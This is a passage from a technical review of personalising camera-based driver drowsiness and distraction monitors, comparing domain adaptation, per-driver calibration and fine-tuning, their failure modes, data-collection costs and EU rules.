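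General models have improved quickly since then, so these scores do not show how well a current one would perform. A developer can easily test this by running a current model on their own footage of drivers it has not seen.

A model that scores well must still be made small and fast enough to run in a car. Wang and colleagues' TriDrive system uses a large pretrained model to interpret video of the road, which took 3.29 seconds per clip. They therefore trained a much smaller network to reproduce the large model's outputs, a technique called distillation. With the smaller network, the system updated its warnings five times a second. A developer of driver monitoring could likewise use a large model in the laboratory and put only the distilled version in the vehicle.

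### Removing the camera or the driver from the embedding

If embeddings group by camera or by driver, training can directly discourage that grouping. Celona, Bianco and Napoletano (2026) do this for the camera in *Cross-Camera Distracted Driver Classification Through Feature Disentanglement and Contrastive Learning*. Their network, DBMNet, learns from the camera positions in the 100-Driver dataset and processes each image in four steps.

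1. A small network turns the image into a list of numbers, f.
2. A camera classifier estimates which training camera the image most resembles, for instance 80% camera 1 and 20% camera 2.
3. DBMNet has learned one list of weights for each training camera. It mixes these lists in the same proportions and multiplies f by the result, number by number. A number that mainly reflects the camera's position can shrink towards zero.
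4. An activity classifier works from the adjusted list.

Training uses images in threes: a starting image, an image of the same activity from another camera, and an image of a different activity from the same camera. For the adjusted lists, training reduces

1 + d(start, same activity) − d(start, same camera),

where d is the distance between two lists. This pulls together two views of one phone call and pushes apart a phone call and a drink filmed by the same camera. A second term does the opposite for the unadjusted list f, so that the camera classifier has clear information to use.

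Celona and colleagues trained on three cameras and tested on the fourth. In daytime images, accuracy ranged from 62.51% on camera 2 to 11.29% on camera 4, the side view. The reweighting in step 3 raised average accuracy by 5.42 points. On three other datasets, all filmed from an angle similar to camera 4's, accuracy was between 7.71% and 10.51%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among their ten activities. DBMNet also often mistakes normal driving for a distraction, which would cause false alarms in a car.

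Swin Transformer, a larger standard network without this mechanism, got 24.07% on camera 4 and a slightly higher average than DBMNet over all the tests. But it needs about 28 times as much computation, and Celona and colleagues could not get it to run on the small board they used to represent in-car hardware. DBMNet's advantage is mostly that it gets similar accuracy with much less computation.

Unsupervised domain adaptation takes another route. It combines labelled data from one setting with unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used. Bhalla, Hellert and Kasneci (2025), in *Cross-View Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Driver Monitoring System*, apply it to Drive&Act in two phases. The first uses labelled infrared video from three cameras and gives clips of the same activity similar embeddings, whichever camera filmed them. The second adds unlabelled colour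 video. The model guesses the activity in each colour clip, pairs the clip with infrared clips of that activity, and adjusts its parameters to reduce

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ².

Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the i-th number in the infrared embeddings and the j-th number in the colour embeddings, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term makes each number mean the same thing in both kinds of video, and the second penalises duplication between different numbers. If the model's predictions are wrong, as is likely for a driver whose phone calls look like normal driving, this step reinforces the mistake.

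With the better of two networks, accuracy on a camera view absent from training rose from 21.71% to 38.92%. The first phase alone reached 38.63%, so the unlabelled colour video added almost nothing to that gain. The video did serve its own purpose, raising accuracy on colour video from 41.99% to 89.25%. On a different dataset, accuracy rose from 9.89% to 24.94%, which is still too low to be usable.

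Accuracy was about 85% on the two extra camera views included in training, more than twice the accuracy on the unseen view. This is a strong reason to include the production camera's position in the training data.

Bhalla and colleagues do not say whether the same drivers appear in more than one split of their data. Like Celona and colleagues, they try to reduce the effect of differences between cameras and recording conditions, but the same methods could in principle be applied to differences between drivers. A developer would replace the camera labels with driver codes and train the network to give similar embeddings to the same activity performed by different people. A new driver might also be easier to handle than a new camera, because one of 50 training drivers may look fairly similar to the new driver, whereas a match is less likely among only three cameras.

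Some evidence suggests that removing identity information helps models detect distraction. The correction in *Zero-Shot Distracted Driver Detection via Vision Language Models with Double Decoupling*, which includes this step, gave better results than earlier CLIP-based detectors. The same approach could make drowsiness detection worse, because a model that has learned to ignore everything distinctive about a face may also ignore the features that hint at what is normal for that face.

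### More cameras and other sensors

*Driver-Net* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2025) uses three cameras to judge whether a driver is ready to take over from an automated car. Head angles come from the front camera, body posture from a side camera, and hand position from a camera over the shoulder. The network combines these measurements with features taken from the three videos. Thirty drivers took part in a simulator at the University of Leeds, and two experts labelled the last frame of each clip as "ready" or "not ready".

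Head angles alone gave 43.2% accuracy, hand position 69.3% and posture 71.1%. All three together gave 86.94%, and adding the video features raised accuracy to 95.4% in a five-fold cross-validation. The abstract lists an accuracy of 95.8%, but in the detailed results that number is the precision.

Rezaei and Azarmi do not say that they used different drivers for training and testing. There were 540 clips from each camera, or 18 per driver on average, so a random split would put practically every driver in both sets. The published counts also cast doubt on the comparison of single cues. Of 1,620 videos, 654 were "ready", and about half of the 1,222 training videos were "ready". That would leave only about 41 "ready" videos among the 398 for testing, so a model that always answered "not ready" would score 90%, higher than the reported 86.94%. The cross-validation used the whole dataset, where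 always answering "not ready" would score only 60%, so its 95.4% is more meaningful.

The study makes it plausible that hands and posture carry information about readiness that head angles lack, but it does not show that extra cameras reduce the unseen-driver gap. A developer could test this by training one model on the front camera and another on all three, then comparing them on the same unseen drivers.

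Every camera also needs a mounting place, wiring, processing power and enough infrared light at night. Driver-Net took 22 to 62 milliseconds per input, depending on the version, but it ran on a workstation graphics card. The over-the-shoulder camera is especially awkward to fit, and Rezaei and Azarmi acknowledge that a tall or large driver can block its view. An extra camera can therefore add a failure that depends on who is driving. For detecting distraction, the most useful single addition is probably a camera aimed at the hands and lap, because it can show a phone that the face camera cannot.

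Signals that the car already has are easier to add. The TriDrive system combines the driver's posture with steering, pedal use, speed and a view of the road, so it can treat a glance at a phone differently at a red light than in moving traffic. Wang and colleagues compared its warning scores with human judgements of when a warning was due. Given one moment that deserved a warning and one that did not, TriDrive ranked them correctly 72.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% for a baseline derived from openpilot, an existing driver-assistance system. Fourteen people who drove with both TriDrive and openpilot's monitor found TriDrive's warnings more appropriate and better timed, but also more annoying.

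Such context helps determine whether a lapse matters, but it cannot correct a wrong measurement of the driver's gaze or eyelids. Pulse and other physiological sensors could add evidence about the driver, but their readings also differ from person to person.

### Are scale and variety enough?

Most of these special mechanisms might be unnecessary if a carmaker recorded thousands of people in the production car and started from the best pretrained model available, because the unseen-driver gap could shrink until it no longer mattered. There is a good case for this approach, since accidental links between a driver's appearance and the label become rarer as the number of drivers grows, and a carmaker has access to far more drivers than any university. The plain Swin Transformer did better on the hardest camera than a network designed for that problem. Ahsani and Khalaj's system, trained on a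 large dataset, also still worked reasonably well on new people in new vehicles. Meng and colleagues likewise argue that vision-language models generalise better than small specialised ones to hazards that nobody listed in advance.

Several results seem to weaken the argument for recruiting more drivers, but they do not refute it. General models did worse than a small trained one on acted fatigue and distraction, the largest Qwen2.5-VL did worse than the smallest on driver attention, and millions of extra posture frames barely improved TriDrive's forecasts. These results mostly concern larger models or more frames, and none tests what happens when a developer goes from 50 drivers to 5,000 with the same camera.

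The better objection to this approach is that some errors come from information missing from the image. Suppose two drivers' eyelids are both 6 mm apart. The first driver's eyes open that far when wide awake, but the second's normally open to 10 mm, so their lids are drooping heavily. If nothing else in the two images distinguishes the drivers' states, a model has to give the same answer for both and will be wrong about one of them. Training on more people can improve its estimate of how common each case is, but cannot reveal which case an image shows. The personal gaze offset is a similar problem because it depends on the position of the fovea, which the image does not show.

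A model that uses a longer stretch of video could do better. After ten minutes, the video might include the second driver's eyes fully open, and the model could measure the droop against that. But it would then be using data from the new driver, which is in effect a form of adaptation.

If a well-trained shared model's errors keep falling as the developer adds training drivers, recruiting more people is still worthwhile. If the errors have stopped falling, and each driver's errors are consistently in one direction while the average error over all drivers is close to zero, the model has learned the typical driver and needs information about the new one.

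## Adapting the model to one driver

Driver calibration sets a few person-specific values, such as normal eye opening, and leaves the model unchanged. Per-driver fine-tuning further trains some or all of the model's parameters on data from the driver. Calibration takes seconds or minutes and may need no labels, while fine-tuning usually needs labelled examples of every state the monitor has to recognise. In most published tests of either method, adaptation and evaluation use data from the same sitting, whereas a customer would calibrate once and then drive for months.

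### Personal eye and mouth thresholds

The least demanding method is a five-second calibration. In Ersoy and colleagues' system, the driver sits in a neutral posture with eyes open and mouth closed while the software averages the eye and mouth aspect ratios. It then treats the eyes as closed when their ratio falls below 75% of that driver's average, and the driver as yawning when the mouth ratio rises above 140% of its average. Averaging over 15 frames keeps blinks and speech from triggering warnings.

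The two drivers in the earlier example had open-eye measurements of 0.21 and 0.32. Their personal thresholds would be about 0.16 and 0.24, so each driver's eyes would count as closed once the lids drooped by 25%. PERCLOS usually requires 80% closure, so a developer cannot combine this threshold with published PERCLOS limits such as 12%.

The abstract reports a 2–3% gain in accuracy, but in the detailed results accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points on eyes, to 93.23%, and by 1.3 points on yawns, to 97.23%. Comparing the personal thresholds with the best single threshold for the same people would show how much of the gain comes from personalisation.

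Two image classifiers that used the same parameters for every driver did even better, at 99.10% on eyes and 98.80% on yawns. Personal thresholds still have a use. Ersoy and colleagues do not report excluding the test subjects from the training data, so the classifiers may have scored higher because they had already seen those faces. The classifiers also decide only whether an eye is open or shut, and cannot tell whether a half-lowered lid is normal for a particular driver.

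This five-second calibration is short enough for any monitor with a fixed eyelid rule. The same five seconds could also set the limit for a drooping head. They are too short to calibrate blink length, because a driver who blinks 15 times a minute will blink only about once in that time.

### A baseline of normal glances

A learned classifier can also use a personal reference. In *Driver Glance Classification In-the-wild*, Banerjee, Joshi and colleagues (2020) built a model that assigns each image to one of six regions: the road, the instrument cluster, the centre stack, the rear-view mirror, the left or the right. They also built a personalised version.

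1. Average the driver's road-facing images, pixel by pixel, into one baseline picture of the face and one of the eyes.
2. Pass the baseline and the current image through the same network, which turns each into an embedding of 512 numbers.
3. Subtract the baseline's embedding from the current one.
4. Give the classification head both the difference and the current embedding.

A very short driver may have an unusual embedding even when facing the road, but its difference from their own baseline will be close to zero. The head learned from 60 training drivers how to use such differences, so the model needs only a baseline from a new driver, with no further training.

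On 20 unseen drivers, the average ROC-AUC rose only from 0.966 to 0.967, with a standard deviation of 0.001 over five training runs. ROC-AUC here is the chance that the model gives a higher score for a region to a random image of a driver looking there than to a random image of a driver looking elsewhere. It rose from 0.918 to 0.937 for glances to the right but fell from 0.969 to 0.961 for the road. Drivers look at the road most of the time, so even a small loss there could add false alarms.

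Banerjee and colleagues do not report results for each driver, so a large benefit for one unusually short person could fail to show in the average. Their baselines also came from frames that people had labelled as road-facing. A car would have to find such frames itself, for instance by treating the driver's most common head position at speed on a straight road as road-facing.

### Subtracting the driver's average

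The correction in *Zero-Shot Distracted Driver Detection via Vision Language Models with Double Decoupling* also subtracts a personal reference, but it averages over everything the driver does. For a driver with N images x₁ to x_N, it calculates the mean embedding and subtracts it from each image's embedding E(xᵢ):

ē = (1/N) Σᵢ E(xᵢ), and êᵢ = E(xᵢ) − ē.

Two further changes concern the written descriptions. The first rewrites them to describe what is visible in the image, so "driving safely" becomes a description of both hands on the wheel. The second spreads out the descriptions' embeddings by making them perpendicular to one another with the smallest possible adjustment. The system then picks the description whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's, meaning the smallest angle between the two.

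On the SAM-DD dataset, top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the system's first choice is right) varied greatly depending on which parts were combined.

| Parts used | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 66.5 |
| Subtraction alone | 52.5 |
| Subtraction and new descriptions | 57.2 |
| Subtraction and perpendicular embeddings | 63.2 |
| New descriptions and perpendicular embeddings, no subtraction | 56.5 |
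| All three | 75.9 |

Miyata and colleagues explain that subtraction changes the angles of the image embeddings but leaves the descriptions close together, so the system confuses more classes. The full method also raised accuracy on the State Farm images from 45.5% to 54.6%. On SAM-DD, it cut the share of distracted images classed as safe from 32.6% to 10.9%.

Even so, the full method misclassified 13.6% of safe-driving images as distractions. If 950 of 1,000 frames showed safe driving, it would produce about 129 false detections and 45 correct ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged frames would show a distraction. Smoothing the predictions over time would remove some of these errors.

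The subtraction may stop working on the road, because real drivers spend most of their time driving normally. The published precision, recall and miss rate imply that about 44% of the SAM-DD test images showed safe driving. The other 56% showed distractions and went into the same average.

A calculation with two classes shows why this matters. Let a be the part of the embedding that comes from the driver's appearance, n the part from normal driving and d the part from distraction. If a share p of the frames is normal, then

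mean = a + pn + (1 − p)d
normal frame − mean = (1 − p)(n − d)
distracted frame − mean = p(d − n).

The driver's appearance cancels, as intended. But when 95% of frames are normal, a normal frame keeps only 5% of the class difference n − d, compared with 56% at the proportions in SAM-DD. Suppose the class difference has length 1, and small movements and changes of light add noise of length 0.2 to each frame. The class difference left in a normal frame is then nearly three times as large as the noise at the SAM-DD proportions, but only a quarter as large with 95% normal driving. Cosine similarity ignores length, so in the second case the frame's direction is mostly noise, and almost any of the descriptions could be the closest. Distracted frames keep 95% of the difference, so the likely result is many false alarms during normal driving.

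Experiments in general image recognition support this. *NOTE* (2022) tested methods that recalculate a model's normalisation statistics from the latest test images. The models became much less accurate when similar images arrived one after another, because the recalculation removed meaningful differences between images.

Subtracting an average can help when the average carries little useful information. Gül and colleagues subtracted the mean of each ten-second window from a pulse sensor's signal, whose level depends on how well the sensor touches the skin. Accuracy on unseen drivers rose from 15.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give about 17%. Subtracting the window mean from camera embeddings could erase the evidence that a driver stared at a phone for the whole window.

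Miyata and colleagues suggest estimating the driver's mean from unlabelled frames at the start of use. They leave open how many frames this takes, how to update the mean and what happens when the driver's appearance changes. Existing datasets are enough for a first check, which would calculate each driver's mean from a sample in which 95% of the images show safe driving, apply it to that driver's other images and count the false alarms.

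If false alarms jump, one fix is to average each class separately and then weight the classes equally, but this needs examples of behaviour the driver may not yet have shown. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) avoid that need by placing the origin near the average of one synthetic example per class. But their origin is the same for everyone, so it does not remove an individual's appearance. A more promising fix for driver monitoring is to train a head on differences from normal driving, as Banerjee and colleagues did. Subtracting a fixed baseline leaves the distance between normal and distracted frames unchanged, and a trained head can learn where the boundary lies.

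### Gaze calibration from labelled images

Correcting a personal gaze offset requires images for which the true gaze direction is known. *Pose-Robust Calibration Strategy for Point-of-Gaze Estimation on Mobile Phones* (2025) describes the usual routine, in which the user looks at five or nine marked points while the camera records. A simple correction subtracts the average error at those points. More complex corrections also allow for head position or fine-tune the gaze model.

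*DiTGaze* (Panchalingam, Bodala and Middleton, 2026) describes a system designed to get more out of very few images. The system first fits a three-dimensional head model to the person, which takes about 30 seconds. It then redraws the person's face with the eyes turned in new directions and fine-tunes a gaze network on a total of 200 real and synthetic images. The table gives the average error for 15 unseen people.

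| Labelled images per person | Fine-tuned on real images only | Real and synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1° | 5.7° |
| 3 | 8.8° | 5.4° |
| 5 | 6.8° | 5.2° |
| 9 | 6.7° | 4.8° |

The synthetic images clearly help, and one real image with them gave better results than nine without. But the table has no result for the network before fine-tuning, so it does not show that calibration beats leaving the network alone. There is some reason to doubt that it does. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 4.83° for the same type of network on the same dataset without calibration. That study split the data differently and may have put the same people in training and test, but fine-tuning on a handful of images can easily make a network worse.

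None of these pictures came from cars. When Panchalingam and colleagues moved to a second dataset with different cameras and lighting, the error with nine real images plus synthetic ones was 9.5°. On a dashboard 70 cm away, the measured gaze point would be almost 12 cm off. Generating the synthetic images took about another half a minute on a data-centre graphics card, so a carmaker would probably have to generate them outside the car.

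Cao and colleagues leave the gaze network alone and fit a small personal formula to its output. It starts from eight measurements: two gaze angles, three coordinates for the position of the head and three angles for its orientation. Adding their squares and products gives 44 terms, and a weighted sum of these predicts where on the screen the person is looking. For the horizontal position u, the fit minimises

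Σₖ ωₖ(uₖ − ûₖ)² + α‖w‖²,

where uₖ is the true position in image k, ûₖ is the predicted one, and ωₖ gives more weight to points near the screen's edge. The last term penalises large weights w, because 44 terms could otherwise fit the noise in a small calibration set.

Nine people looked at 25 points each in a driving simulator. On points left out of the fit, the average error was 0.38°, and 95% of errors were below 0.74°. That is accurate enough to tell one row of dashboard controls from the next. But each person calibrated and took the test in one sitting, with their head in nearly the same place. If the driver moves the seat, the formula has to work outside the range of its data, where its squared and product terms can produce large errors.

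The on-road test is less convincing than it looks. Cao and colleagues calibrated their system separately for each of 75 recordings. They used 30% of the frames (about 490 per recording), spread evenly through the drive, so almost every test frame was close in time to a calibration frame. The true gaze points came from eye-tracking glasses, which ordinary drivers do not wear. The system found the right target in 84.82% of test frames, but always answering "road" would have scored 86.4%. Its 79.92% accuracy on cars, people, bicycles, signs and traffic lights is more informative, but it was also measured after calibration on the same drive.

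For a driver monitor, a few well-chosen calibration points are more practical than 25, because a longer calibration takes more of the driver's time and collects more legally protected personal data. The points should lie on both sides of the boundaries that trigger warnings, and the driver should look at them from more than one seat position.

### Fine-tuning some or all of the parameters

A carmaker can limit fine-tuning to a small part of the model. *Situation Awareness for Driver-Centric Driving Style Adaptation* (2024) describes this approach for learning how someone drives. The manufacturer trains a large image network on data from many cars and freezes it, and each car then trains only a small head for its own driver.

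Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can adapt deeper layers of the model while training relatively few parameters. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and B and A have an inner dimension of 8, training sets 16,000 numbers instead of a million. *GazeAgent* (2026), a system for AI glasses, trains such an adapter for each wearer. The median gaze error was 2.7° with personalisation and 5.0° without it.

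The closest evidence from in-car cameras on fine-tuning a whole network comes from a study of hand gestures, not driver state. In *It's all about you*, Gomaa, Reyes and Feld (2023) used a depth camera on a car's ceiling to film 83 people making six gestures, such as swiping and pointing. They trained a shared model on some of these people, then fine-tuned all its parameters separately for each of the others.

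| Shared model | Before fine-tuning (%) | After (%) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.0 | 70.7 | 19% |
| With shifted copies of the training images | 79.9 | 86.4 | 32% |
| With shifted copies and more training people | 84.7 | 90.5 | 38% |

Adding shifted copies improved the shared model by about 16 points, more than twice the gain from fine-tuning the basic version, so it makes sense to fix such weaknesses in the shared model first. Personal data still helped afterwards and removed a larger share of the remaining errors, although the last row is based on only 11 people.

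Small amounts of data improved accuracy substantially. With the best shared model, two examples of each gesture raised accuracy to 87.8%, 14 raised it to 90.4%, and 20 added almost nothing more. But accuracy improved steadily only for some people. For others, it fell before it rose or hardly changed.

Examples of drowsiness would be the most valuable for fine-tuning a drowsiness monitor, but they are also the hardest to get because nobody can become drowsy on request. Swipes and phone calls are easier to record, since a driver can perform a swipe when asked and mime a phone call in a parked car.

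The largest reported advantage for personal models comes from *Human Centered Non Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, which used a wristband rather than a camera. The wristband measured four men's pulse, skin conductance, temperature and movement while a partly automated Toyota Prius drove them on public highways. The software sorted their awareness into four levels. Models trained only on the driver's own data averaged 92.68% accuracy, compared with about 54% for models trained on the other three drivers.

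The personal models' accuracy is probably inflated, because a random split put overlapping samples in the training and test sets. Each sample covered 30 seconds and started three seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring samples shared 27 seconds of signal. Each man also took part in only one session, so his model was not tested on another day. Models trained on data from the driver and two others were still 82% to 91% accurate on that driver, so most of the advantage came from including the driver's data rather than from excluding other people's. The study supports testing personal models, but it does not estimate how much fine-tuning would improve a camera-based monitor.

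### Learning a tired driver as normal

Calibration assumes that the driver is in a normal state, so calibrating when the driver is already exhausted makes the monitor less sensitive. Suppose a driver's eyes have an aspect ratio of 0.32 when alert, so a threshold of 75% of that value would be 0.24. If they calibrate with drooping lids at 0.24, the threshold becomes 0.18, and their lids must droop by 44% from the alert level, instead of 25%, before the eyes count as closed.

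A baseline that updates during the trip can also adjust gradually to drooping eyelids and hide the change. Suppose the driver's eye opening falls steadily by 30% over two hours, and the baseline is a running average with a time constant of 20 minutes. The baseline lags the decline by about 20 minutes. At the end, the eyes are 30% less open than at the start but only about 7% below the baseline, so a rule that triggers at 25% below the baseline never does.

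To check whether calibrating on a sleepy driver makes the monitor miss later drowsiness, testers can record each person rested on one day and sleepy on another, calibrate the monitor once on each recording, and compare the misses on a further drowsy recording. The monitor can reduce this risk by keeping the widest reliable eye opening from several earlier trips and letting the baseline fall only very slowly. This doesn't help on the first trip, when a sleepy person with large eyes can look the same as a rested person with narrow ones. Until the monitor has data from several days, it should limit how far the personal threshold may drop below the standard one.

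### Forgetting rare dangerous states

Fine-tuning on everyday driving gives the model thousands of examples of normal behaviour and few or none of a driver falling asleep, so little or nothing in the training preserves its ability to recognise sleep. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) reports a severe example of this effect from general image recognition. Fine-tuning a model on only some of its classes raised accuracy on those classes by roughly 60 points but lowered accuracy on the missing classes from about 23% to 3%.

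Banerjee and colleagues found forgetting in driver monitoring too, when they fine-tuned their glance model separately on two new datasets. Its ROC-AUC on the original drivers fell from 0.966 to 0.875 with the first dataset and to 0.807 with the second. Training on old and new data together kept that score at 0.963 and 0.956, respectively. When tested on the new datasets, the jointly trained model did about as well as the fine-tuned one on the first and better on the second.

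The risk grows if the monitor adapts without labels by learning from its own predictions. For the driver in SAM-DD whose texting and reaching behind were mostly classified as safe driving, each update would reinforce that error. According to *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), adapting on unbalanced data can in extreme cases make a model assign everything to the most common class. Everyday driving is even more unbalanced than the image streams in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), where 50 of 1,000 classes supply 84% of the images. That paper uses such streams because long unbalanced stretches let these errors build up.

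In *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Jang, Han and colleagues (2025) try to limit the problem by adapting the model only on samples that seem reliable. They used brain-wave signals recorded in a simulator, so their method is untested on camera images.

A monitor that labels everything as "normal driving" raises no false alarms, so its owner may think it has improved. After every update, the developer should therefore test the adapted model on a fixed set of recordings of other people using phones, taking long glances away from the road and closing their eyes, and reject the update if the model misses more of these than before. During development, the test drivers should also act out the distractions that can be staged safely, because an adapted model can still detect other people's phone use but miss this driver's.

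*GazeAgent* mixes stored examples into training and installs an update only if it improves results on the wearer's own validation data. Gomaa and colleagues similarly kept eight recordings of each gesture for validation, which almost eliminated drops in accuracy between larger updates. If a driver monitor's validation data contain no drowsy driving, this check will not detect an update that destroys drowsiness detection.

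### Fitting one day's clothes and light

A model fine-tuned on one trip can learn that the driver wears a red scarf and that the sun comes from the left. These features remain useful for the rest of the trip, so they will raise the model's score in a test on the last ten minutes. Gül and colleagues' video model had this advantage when it scored 86.7% on the final part of recordings after training on the earlier parts.

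The most important check is therefore a test on a later day, with the same driver, car and camera but different clothes and light. Both the shared and the adapted model should run on the same later images. If the adapted model does better than the shared one on the first day but worse on the later day, it has learned details specific to the first day. As with a shared model, tuning needs a separate group of drivers, and results need to be reported for each driver, because an average gain can hide a new, complete failure for one person.

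Three short recordings from different days will probably adapt the model to the driver better than one long recording, for the same reason that adding drivers to the training data helps more than adding frames of the same drivers. *EyeTheia* (2026), a general eye-tracking toolbox, avoids the need for recordings from different days by fine-tuning at the start of each session, but few drivers would put up with this before every trip.

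With adapted models, the car can also load the wrong person's version, which cannot happen with a shared model. Gomaa and colleagues found that accuracy on other people fell as a model adapted to one person. They consider this harmless if the car switches models with the driver's profile, but a husband may drive under his wife's profile. Testers should run each adapted model on other drivers, and the car should return to the shared model whenever it cannot confirm who is driving.

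### Choosing a method

Developers should choose the adaptation method based on the pattern of errors in recordings made on later days, starting with the lightest method that addresses the cause. Light methods also leave the model's parameters unchanged, which makes approval simpler than for a model that differs from car to car.

| Pattern of errors | Method | Data from the driver | Measured effect | Check before use |
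|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks are correct, but alert eyes count as closed | Personal threshold | 5 seconds, eyes open | 1.5 points on eyes, 1.3 on yawns | Calibrate while the driver is sleepy |
| Normal posture looks like a glance away | Baseline of normal glances | Road-facing frames | 0.001 in ROC-AUC | False alarms while facing the road |
| Embeddings group by driver | Subtraction of the driver's mean | Unlabelled frames of varied behaviour | 9.4 points with two other changes, a loss of 14 alone | Recalculate the mean from 95% normal driving |
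| Gaze is off by a constant angle | Gaze calibration | Looks at known points | 0.38° error in one simulator session, 4.8° with nine images outside cars | Move the seat and test on a later day |
| Errors on activities the driver can safely act out | Fine-tuning, smallest part first | Labelled examples of each activity, from several days | About 6 points on hand gestures, unknown for driver state | Rare dangerous states, a later day, the wrong driver |
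| Face or hands are out of view, or alert and drowsy measurements overlap for the same person | None of these; change the camera or add a sensor | None | Not applicable | Repeat the test with the new hardware |

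## What it costs to collect data from every driver

Per-driver fine-tuning needs labelled examples of normal and dangerous states from each driver, recorded on several days and in different light. An ordinary owner can supply some of these examples by driving and others by acting them out on request, but cannot supply examples of real drowsiness. EU law also limits what data the car may keep, even if the driver is willing.

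### What an owner can supply

| Data | Can an owner supply it? | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving, by day and night | Yes, on every trip | Assumed from speed and a straight road, so sometimes wrong |
| Looks at known points | Yes, when using the controls | The button the driver presses |
| Phone use, drinking, reaching behind | Acted, in a parked car | The instruction the driver follows |
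| Real distraction | Yes, often | Someone has to watch the video |
| Real drowsiness | Not on request | The driver's own rating or trained raters |

Recording normal driving takes no extra effort because the camera is already running. Collecting the touchscreen data in the second row takes almost none. People usually look at a touchscreen button as they press it, so each press gives a rough gaze label without a calibration routine.

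Acted distractions take more effort. The car could ask a parked driver to hold a phone to one ear and use the instruction as the label. The labels would be unreliable at the start and end of each action, while the driver picks the phone up or puts it down. *Distracted Driver Dataset*, by Eraqi, Abouelnaga and colleagues, describes labelling each frame and removing these transitions by hand. A car could instead discard the first and last few seconds of each action. The driver would also have to repeat the session on other days. Even with recruited participants, Wang and colleagues filmed only a minority of the people in their 100-Driver dataset in more than one period.

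Researchers stage distractions because real ones are dangerous. Participants in *DMD*, a driver-monitoring dataset from the Spanish research centre Vicomtech, performed illegal or dangerous activities in a stationary car or a simulator. A car owner recording their own data has to act out distractions while parked, because they have no safety officer to choose a safe moment, as the 100-Driver participants did.

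Someone miming a text message in a parked car may stare at the phone throughout, because they don't need to watch the road. A real driver would probably glance up every few seconds, so a model fine-tuned on the mime could learn to associate texting with one long stare. A developer can check for this with a small group of volunteers, by fine-tuning on their acted examples and testing on real distractions that annotators have labelled in recordings of their later drives.

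The study of everyday driving cited earlier found distraction in about half of ordinary stretches, but nobody labels it. The car could prompt drivers after each alert to say whether it was correct, but drivers are poor judges of their own distraction, and their answers would cover only the moments that triggered an alert. The answers would reveal some false alarms but no missed distraction, so they couldn't be used to correct the model's most important errors.

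Drowsiness data is harder still to collect. Under the European Commission's rules, a manufacturer that tests sleepy people on real roads must have a safety backup, such as a second driver with a second set of pedals, so a carmaker could not ask owners to do this alone. If the backup has to intervene, the participant may not drive any further in the test. The same study of everyday driving found observable drowsiness in less than 2% of stretches. Someone who drives an hour a day might therefore accumulate half an hour of it in a month, but the recordings would have no labels showing when it occurred. Asking for a sleepiness rating every five minutes would annoy the driver and might also make them slightly more alert, which would change the state the camera is supposed to record.

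### The bill for a million cars

Wang and colleagues recorded 79.34 hours of video of 100 people, or about 48 minutes each. If a carmaker sold a million cars with two regular drivers each, recording every driver for that long would take nearly 1.6 million hours.

That may be four times too high, because the 79 hours could be the combined footage of four cameras filming at once. In their preprint, Wang and colleagues list the figure as "video duration" and do not say whether it adds the cameras together. Their other numbers allow a rough check. An average of 34.03 images per behaviour implies about 13,800 clips, which matches 157 sessions of 22 behaviours filmed by four cameras. Each behaviour took about 83 seconds, including any pauses, if the 79 hours are driving time, or about 21 seconds if they are combined footage.

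Either reading of 100-Driver is plausible. The *Driver Anomaly Detection (DAD) Dataset*, recorded at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) while people drove in a computer game, has about 30 seconds of each distraction. A Moroccan dataset on IEEE DataPort, a research data repository, took about 15 minutes for ten activities, or 90 seconds each. The table therefore gives both readings, along with the other two datasets.

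| Basis | Time per driver | Two million drivers | Labelling cost per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Driver, if the hours are driving time | 48 minutes | 1,590,000 hours | €32 |
| TUM | 25 minutes | 833,000 hours | €17 |
| IEEE DataPort | 15 minutes | 500,000 hours | €10 |
| 100-Driver, if the hours add up four cameras | 12 minutes | 397,000 hours | €8 |
| One-minute unlabelled calibration | 1 minute | 33,000 hours | None |

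The labelling costs are illustrative and assume that one hour of video takes one hour to label, at €20 an hour. Wang and colleagues employed 20 experts to label their data but do not report the hours or the pay. Labelling every frame by eye would take much longer. At ten hours of work per hour of video, the figure in the first row would rise to about €317 per car.

At the lower rate, the cost of labelling alone would not rule out fine-tuning. People's time is the bigger obstacle. A safety officer would have to be present for every hour of recording, and someone would have to arrange two million appointments. At the same wage, the safety officers would double the bill before any travel. Recording each driver on three days would triple both the bill and the number of appointments. The carmaker would also have to record a new driver whenever a car was sold or a teenager in the family learned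 to drive.

A one-minute calibration avoids nearly all of this, since it needs no labels and takes place during a trip the owner is already making. Even repeating it on every trip takes none of the driver's time. If the monitor gives no warnings while it calibrates, the driver goes without them for 5% of a 20-minute trip. The developer can avoid that gap by using the standard settings until the personal ones are ready.

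The minute also provides much less information. It can show the driver's usual eye opening and head position and perhaps 15 blinks, but it will contain few distractions, if any, and no labels for them. It can be used to correct a threshold that is wrong for this driver's face, but a minute of normal driving cannot correct a model that mistakes this driver's phone calls for normal driving.

### What EU law lets the car learn and keep

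The European Commission's rules set different time limits for the two mandatory warnings. For distraction (ADDW), the system has up to one minute of driving at 20 km/h or more to start measuring the driver's state and calibrate itself. The minute is cumulative, so it can consist of short stretches between traffic lights. Time spent parked does not count, so a carmaker could offer a longer calibration before departure. But the system must switch on automatically above 20 km/h, so it also has to work for a driver who skips this calibration.

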